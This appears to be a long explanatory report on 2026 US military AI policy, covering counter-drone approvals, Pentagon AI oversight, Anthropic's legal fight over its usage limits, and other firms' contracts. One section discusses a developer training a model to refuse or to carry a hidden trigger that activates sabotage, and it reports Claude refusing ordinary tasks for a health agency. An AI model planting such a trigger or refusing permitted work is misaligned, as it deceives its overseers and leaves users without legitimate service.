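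Suppose a base next to a civilian airport wants a jammer that another base has used safely in the desert. A safety engineer fears it will disrupt the navigation of passenger aircraft. If the jammer and its use count as the same, the earlier review stands. To get a new review, the engineer has to show that the airport is a material change that creates a new risk. That should be easy here. With a subtler difference, such as a new software version, much would depend on who decides what counts as "the same".

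Officials who refuse a counter-drone weapon must now put their reasons in writing, which could help an engineer who has good evidence. The general safety standard does not require anyone to record a dissent. If a superior overrules the refusal and an accident follows, investigators will be able to see who refused and why. The 30-day limit also makes sense, since some requests presumably wait for months only because nobody has read them.

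An engineer who is uneasy but lacks data is worse off, because any delay for another test now goes on record. In a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to log every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department's release mentions no matching report for approvals that later cause harm.

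However, the burden of proof has only partly shifted. An interim approval still requires test results that indicate low or manageable risk, so a missing test should count against the weapon. The release does not define how much risk is "manageable".

The corrected version also changed who handles legal reviews. Under the earlier text, completed reviews would have gone to the department's top lawyers through a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, who would also have helped coordinate a review before fielding. Completed reviews now go through the task force's own legal adviser, and the sentence about the review before fielding has been removed. The Pentagon gave Vincent no explanation. The change may be a correction to an organisation chart, but it gives more of the legal paperwork to the body responsible for speeding up approvals.

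These changes all concern weapons used against drones, which have no crew. The memorandum does not change the rules on when troops may fire at a drone, and the department states that this does not authorise "compromises to public or Service member safety". People can still die if a weapon misidentifies a crewed aircraft as a drone. In 2003, Patriot software misidentified aircraft as missiles, and the system shot them down and killed their crews. The department's statement rules out knowingly accepting less safety, but an official and an engineer may disagree about whether a faster approval means less safety.

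In April the Department of War Office of Inspector General began to examine how closely the services follow the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone weapons, according to its *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026). Because the evaluation began before Hegseth's memorandum, it could give investigators a baseline for judging whether faster approvals led to more accidents.

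### Ten projects and three advisers

On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon builds AI into its systems. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten of the department's more than 300 such projects, including some that identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ, gives the main results.

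Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Safety teams are supposed to find risks, so these findings are not alarming in themselves. The other four systems may be safer, or their teams may have looked less thoroughly.

Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo that cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after it entered service. This is worrying for software whose use may grow, because monitoring is how anyone would find out that a tool built for analysts had reached the people who plan strikes. But most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early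 stage.

Ten projects are too few to support conclusions about the other 300. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share between about 12 and 74 per cent. The officials were also reporting on their own projects.

In 2023, the department's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach project teams about the guidelines, received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, leaving one adviser for every 100 or more projects, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told the GAO that better access to such expertise would help them.

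Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are guidance, not binding rules. An engineer whose project ignores them can complain, but the project has not broken a regulation. The GAO recommended that the department address the understaffing and define the duties of the office that oversees AI policy more clearly. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

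### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. This estimate supports his argument that the United States needs many cheap drones soon, but it is weaker support for letting drones choose their own targets, since few drones in that war do so.

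A team called Project Agincourt is to have the Autonomous Warfare Command partly working by 1 October 2027. Its leader, Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine, reports directly to Hegseth. In a memo of 30 November, the team set itself a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

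Sources disagree about how much of the plan needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires legislation. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing law, but the special powers over budgets and purchases that Hegseth wants may require a new law. If Congress does not pass one, West's team expects Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has.

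For safety engineers, the most important question about the command is who will test its weapons. West's office is to develop a way of buying drones that brings together operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. This could improve safety, because soldiers who try a prototype early may find faults while they are still easy to fix, as the special operators in Somalia did with Maven.

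The same arrangement could also leave nobody independent to object. According to National Law Review, one joint task force will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. A four-star officer whose job is to get autonomous weapons into service quickly would then also oversee the judgement on whether they are ready. The Pentagon's independent test office could still examine the results if it had enough staff left.

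## What happened when Anthropic refused two military uses of its AI?

A supplier can write its objections into the contract, which safety engineers inside a weapons programme cannot do. Anthropic's terms for Claude allowed the US military to use the model for a wide range of intelligence and cyber work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to drop both limits or lose its government business. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth excluded the company as a supplier.

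Anthropic sued in two courts, which made much of the private negotiation public. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon. The judges disagreed about the law and about whether Anthropic could make its model enforce the limits.

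### Two limits that the Pentagon had accepted

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

To protect its ordinary commercial model, Anthropic trains it to follow human intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The military's usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

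The department did not treat these two limits as a security problem at the time. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin found no record of anyone at the Pentagon identifying Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

Claude was used in lethal operations despite the limits. The copy inside Maven reportedly ranked targets for the campaign against Iran. This was apparently within Anthropic's terms because people approved the strikes.

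### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's staff AI platform. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would have to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Hegseth's AI strategy required such a clause in all the department's AI services contracts.

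Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against the two uses. Between 4 December and 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's post also gives him a say in approving autonomous weapons.

Amodei mainly argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote on 15 January that his proposals were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

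His case against mass surveillance was only partly about reliability. He feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which better engineering could fix. But he also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold separate records of people's journeys, purchases and contacts, which would reveal little until software combined them for millions of people. A more capable model would make this problem worse. Because of this gap in the law, Anthropic would not accept "lawful" as the only limit.

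The company also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". In a public essay in January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Pentagon officials therefore had some reason to doubt that better test results would end the dispute.

Amodei based his reliability claim on Anthropic's own training and testing. Lin's order contains no error rates and no mention of Pentagon tests showing that Claude could safely do what Anthropic said it could not.

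### Why the Pentagon would not accept the limits

The Pentagon argued that it "must be the one to decide what functions are safe", as Lin put it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The argument is serious because the president and Congress answer to voters for how the armed forces fight, and Amodei does not. Also, if every supplier could rule out lawful uses, an officer relying on ten companies' software would have to plan around ten sets of conditions.

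The wording of the limits could also cause problems in combat. Suppose a base under missile attack switches its guns to automatic and uses Claude to sort the radar tracks. Its crew would have only a minute or two to act, which is too little time to settle whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, a question lawyers could argue about for weeks.

Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December that it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. They seem to have meant this as a concession, but an exception that depends on a phone call comes close to the veto that Hegseth objected to. Amodei replied that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

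In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon's case, put that case in more measured terms than Hegseth did. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it provides AI for critical missions and keeps control over lawful uses of that AI.

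Fox News reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also denied that it wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to have weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. If so, the limits would have made little practical difference to the Pentagon, and the dispute was about who had the right to set them.

However, Parnell's denial may leave out much of what worried Anthropic. Even an autonomous weapon involves a human, who decides to deploy it, but Anthropic would presumably still have called its use lethal autonomous warfare.

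### The deadline and the two threats

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

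He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

The threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth could justify excluding Anthropic only if Claude was too dangerous to use, and compelling it only if the military needed Claude. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The threats made more sense as bargaining, because under either one Anthropic could not keep both its limits and its military business.

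Only forcing Anthropic to supply a model for uses it considered unsafe would have overridden its safety objection. The government threatened to do this but does not appear to have followed through.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

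At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

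Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment the following Monday. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael said his office had taken over this task for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but he was also the official negotiating the contract.

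Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

By then the United States was at war with Iran, and its forces were using Claude. A phase-out was reasonable, because removing software from a targeting system during a campaign could be dangerous. But officials who truly expected the supplier to sabotage that software would have had good reason to remove it sooner.

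### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge each exclusion separately. Hickey explained in Lawfare that companies excluded under the more recent law can directly petition the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress feared attacks on Pentagon systems through the global computer industry | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
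| Key wording | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A supplier may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the designation | 8 April: judges decline to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stayed in force while the case continued.

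Lin ruled on the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban.

Lin held that Section 3252, the basis for the designation, is meant for covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. The law also requires the defence secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth had told Congress that no less drastic measures were available, without discussing any.

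The Pentagon could, for example, have stopped buying Claude. The Pentagon's lawyers said this would not have kept Claude out of other contractors' products, which is a real difficulty because Anthropic supplied the military largely through other companies. But Michael had not raised this problem in his assessment, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules also provide ways to exclude a subcontractor.

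Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and claims against several agencies. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the other designation, MeriTalk reports. According to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority thought that a supplier can "manipulate" a product simply by controlling how it operates, whatever its motives. On this reading, a supplier can be a supply chain risk without being hostile or secretive.

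Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with a US company that openly builds safety limits into its products. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a risk. This contradicts her own words, and the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

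### Did the Pentagon punish a refusal or a public argument?

The two rulings on the supply chain laws can both stand, because a law that applies only when an adversary is involved may not cover conduct that a more loosely worded law does. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, while Katsas found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term they considered essential.

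Anthropic had kept the same limits for about two years without any complaint about security, and talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is strong evidence that the publicity angered them.

But Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract. If Anthropic had signed, he would presumably have left the company alone. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, its judges called the company's refusal "the impetus", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

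Both explanations may be partly right. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier for its own systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a company that makes boots for the army could not use it for its accounts. Those wider measures look much more like punishment. Lin's case concerned these measures, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on an exclusion from defence work.

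The judges also disagreed about whether skipping steps had mattered. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that hearing from Anthropic before the designation "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA. Lin would not assume this, because the company could have corrected a basic misunderstanding about how Claude works.

### Could Anthropic make Claude refuse?

Michael originally feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation. No one rebutted the company's evidence against this in Lin's court. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model also does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

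The government then changed its argument. Its lawyers told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. She concluded that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

Katsas reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". MeriTalk reports that he cited restrictions built into Claude that had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

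Much of this disagreement arose because Lin was mostly concerned with what Anthropic could do after delivering a model, while Katsas was concerned with what it could do before. The evidence is strong that Anthropic could do nothing after delivery, but a developer can still train a model in advance to refuse certain requests. Lin herself listed training among Claude's protections, and noted that Claude Gov had some of the same protections as the commercial version. Katsas was therefore right that training could, in principle, enforce a contractual limit.

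There is much less evidence that Anthropic had used training in this way against the military. The refusals in Lin's account happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. If Katsas was referring to these refusals, they are weak evidence about Claude Gov.

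Testers could measure the risk of ordinary refusals. If they gave Claude Gov 3,000 requests typical of real operations and it refused none, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than about one in 1,000 similar requests. The Pentagon already tests each new model with prompts that imitate real use.

However, testing cannot rule out sabotage. A hostile developer could train a model to work normally until it met a particular cue, which testers would be unlikely to try. The sabotage the Pentagon fears is technically possible, but the same concern applies to every company that supplies such models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested only on its distrust of Anthropic.

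The courts also differed over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas cited a dispute about whether Anthropic's contract barred this use, and thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. In Lin's account, one unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a comment to a software vendor. Nobody recorded whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or its morality. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly permitted it. The executive's comment is weak evidence that Claude would have refused an order, though an officer who heard about it might reasonably have asked for reassurance.

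When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But the judges worried that a weapon would fail to fire when needed, while Amodei worried that it would fire when it should not. Officers and engineers had disagreed in the same way about safety devices on nuclear bombs. If Claude is that unpredictable, both worries support one of the limits Anthropic wanted to keep, that Claude should not decide by itself whether to fire.

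### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company said the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor.

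Anthropic also argued that the ruling conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own decisions on fair procedure. In August that court had ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Katsas thought it was enough that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about its exclusion and let it contest the decision afterwards. The full court may want to explain why an American company should get less warning than Hesai, though the Pentagon could reply that it acted against Anthropic under a different law and during a war.

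On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

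For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies and with defence contractors for their non-military work. The company had told her that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

Parts of the government have still dealt with Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

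### Was Anthropic overruled?

Anthropic objected in writing, and the official with authority over the contract rejected the objection. The release of the Chinook Mk 2 in 1993 was similar in that respect, but the RAF went on to fly the helicopter that its engineers could not endorse, whereas the Pentagon set out to stop using Claude. Anthropic never removed the two limits, and no public evidence shows that the military used the model to select and attack people without human approval or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

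Hegseth overruled the company's claim that a supplier may limit lawful military uses by contract. He did not show that its judgement about reliability was wrong, and he had called its concerns understandable. The objection also seems never to have gone through the Pentagon's safety procedures. The Pentagon said it did not want the disputed uses. No public record describes a programme to build an autonomous weapon around Claude, so engineers had no hazard to rate and senior officials had no weapon to review.

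How much the refusal protects anyone depends on what replaces Claude. If the Pentagon puts a model with the same weaknesses into an autonomous weapon, the refusal will have kept Claude out of that weapon without making the people it endangers any safer. The Pentagon's testers and reviewers would then have to raise the objection again, with less outside support.

Anthropic could also refuse more easily than many suppliers. Morton Thiokol's managers gave in within half an hour when NASA, the only customer for their shuttle boosters, disliked their advice, but Anthropic had a large commercial business to fall back on. Even so, more than 100 of its business customers told it they were worried about the government's measures, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A smaller company whose engineers have doubts about a military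 use may now decide not to write those doubts into a contract.

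## What did other AI companies and their staff do?

Anthropic's chief executive objected himself, and he had the authority to refuse the contract. At Google and OpenAI, most of the objections came from employees, who could only try to persuade the managers who signed the contracts. Google's employees succeeded in 2018, over the Project Maven contract, but not in 2026.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

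In 2018 Google was supplying Maven with AI to analyse drone video. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Google's management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

Google also published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. According to Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), these principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract the same year. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, until June 2026.

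The weapons pledge was narrower than it sounded because it referred to a technology's principal purpose. Injury is not the principal purpose of a general model such as Google's Gemini, which can both draft letters and rank targets, so Google could have argued that selling Gemini to the Pentagon was consistent with the pledge.

In February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Management was free to withdraw the promise because Google had made it to the public, not to a customer or regulator who could hold the company to it.

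### What OpenAI's contract adds to existing law

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibited military use of its models until January 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules so that its work with the Department of Defense could proceed. OpenAI said it had wanted to make the rules clearer. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to develop military prototypes. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes these contracts, which the news site obtained by suing the government.

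On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The next day, it published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

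This limit applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human to confirm every target. Suppose the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI model to choose which vehicles a group of drones attacks, and the senior reviewers agreed. Policy would then not require a human to choose each target, so the contract apparently would not forbid the use. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have forbidden it whatever the reviewers decided.

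A supplier normally cannot enforce an internal Pentagon policy, but if its contract includes the policy, breaking the policy is also a breach of contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. Its contract repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. If OpenAI found out that officials had waived a test, it would have grounds to object.

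OpenAI also claims that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if the Pentagon later relaxes them. This could matter a great deal, because officials have been rewriting the directive since June. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The contract's sentence on testing helps OpenAI a little, because it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control cites no date. Even if the contract did hold the Pentagon to the 2023 directive, the senior reviewers could still approve the drones in the example.

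OpenAI relies on technical protections as well as the wording. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons that remain in contact. The cloud limit also restricts the Pentagon little at present, because a Google researcher told Nolan that models like these are too large and slow to run inside a drone. President Trump's June memorandum curbs changes by suppliers, which may restrict OpenAI's control over its safety software.

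Customers boycotted ChatGPT over the deal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March the company announced new terms that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data the Pentagon has bought. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". None of the new terms concerned autonomous weapons.

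The published extracts leave out much of the contract. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft whose wording it had rejected, and the Pentagon said no active contract contained that wording. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the February contract.

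### The terms other companies accepted

In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google has not published the contract, so the public knows its terms mainly from press reports, including Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who controls the safety settings |
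|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic before delivery; it could change nothing afterwards |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Gemini "should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight and control | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request |
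| xAI | None publicly known beyond "all lawful use" | Not public |

Experts told Nolan that the words "should not" place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, thought Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He considered Google's terms more permissive than OpenAI's, but cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances.

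Google's internal ethics review stopped one project. In February the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The reviewers could judge that project because they knew what the product was for. They will have little to judge when Google supplies a general model for any lawful purpose on a classified network, because the company will not learn about most of the model's uses.

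On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering "lawful operational use" with eight companies, which the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. One contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, which does not name the company. Microsoft signed less than two months after filing a brief under its own name that asked a court to help Anthropic (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft could, without contradiction, believe that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic unlawfully and still want the Pentagon's business.

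### Petitions, a court brief and resignations

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, announced her resignation on 7 March. Early reports called her the company's head of robotics, but OpenAI said she had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Her job does not seem to have included judging whether a military use was safe.

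She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got". She also thought OpenAI had announced the deal before it had sufficiently defined the limits (posts quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). The last publicly known change to OpenAI's terms came five days before she left, so her resignation does not appear to have altered the contract.

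Two days after her announcement, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The employees acted in their personal capacities and called the supply chain risk designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power" (Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government*).

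According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The brief added to their fear that Google might pull out again, an effect its signatories may not have expected. The brief may have slowed the negotiations, but Google signed within two months.

Turner had signed the brief too. He had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, but Google had not asked him to assess the military contract. He organised a petition to Dean that gathered about 250 signatures. He also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for limits that Google could offer the Pentagon, which included an internal body to review military contracts. Management could overrule this body but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to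 the company's AI staff.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received an evaluation, though he says there may have been a legitimate reason for that. Senior managers told him not to worry, because Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. This is only Turner's account, but if it is accurate, nobody at Google ever rejected his objection. In a US weapons programme, a named official has to sign off on a serious hazard, but Google's managers could leave Turner's proposal unanswered until the contract made it irrelevant.

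On 27 April more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Hours later the press reported that Google had signed a contract for such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, but the contract stayed in place.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that employees have less influence now because layoffs have made them easier to ignore and because, after 2018, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Signing was also less risky for Google because rivals had already accepted similar terms, and refusing seemed riskier after what happened to Anthropic. DeepMind employees in Britain voted in May to unionise over the military contracts, Fortune reported.

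Turner thought Google could easily replace 100 research engineers but not Dean. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to resign, but nothing public suggests he did. Dean had left Google by early August, more than three months after the deal, and no public information connects his departure to the deal.

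Turner resigned in June, and two more DeepMind employees left over military work in October. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, objected mainly on grounds of reliability. He said that current models were "not robust enough" for classified military use and that Google's oversight was inadequate. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined to work on electrical grids, objected on grounds of conscience. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she did not want to help make it easier "to escalate the brutality of war".

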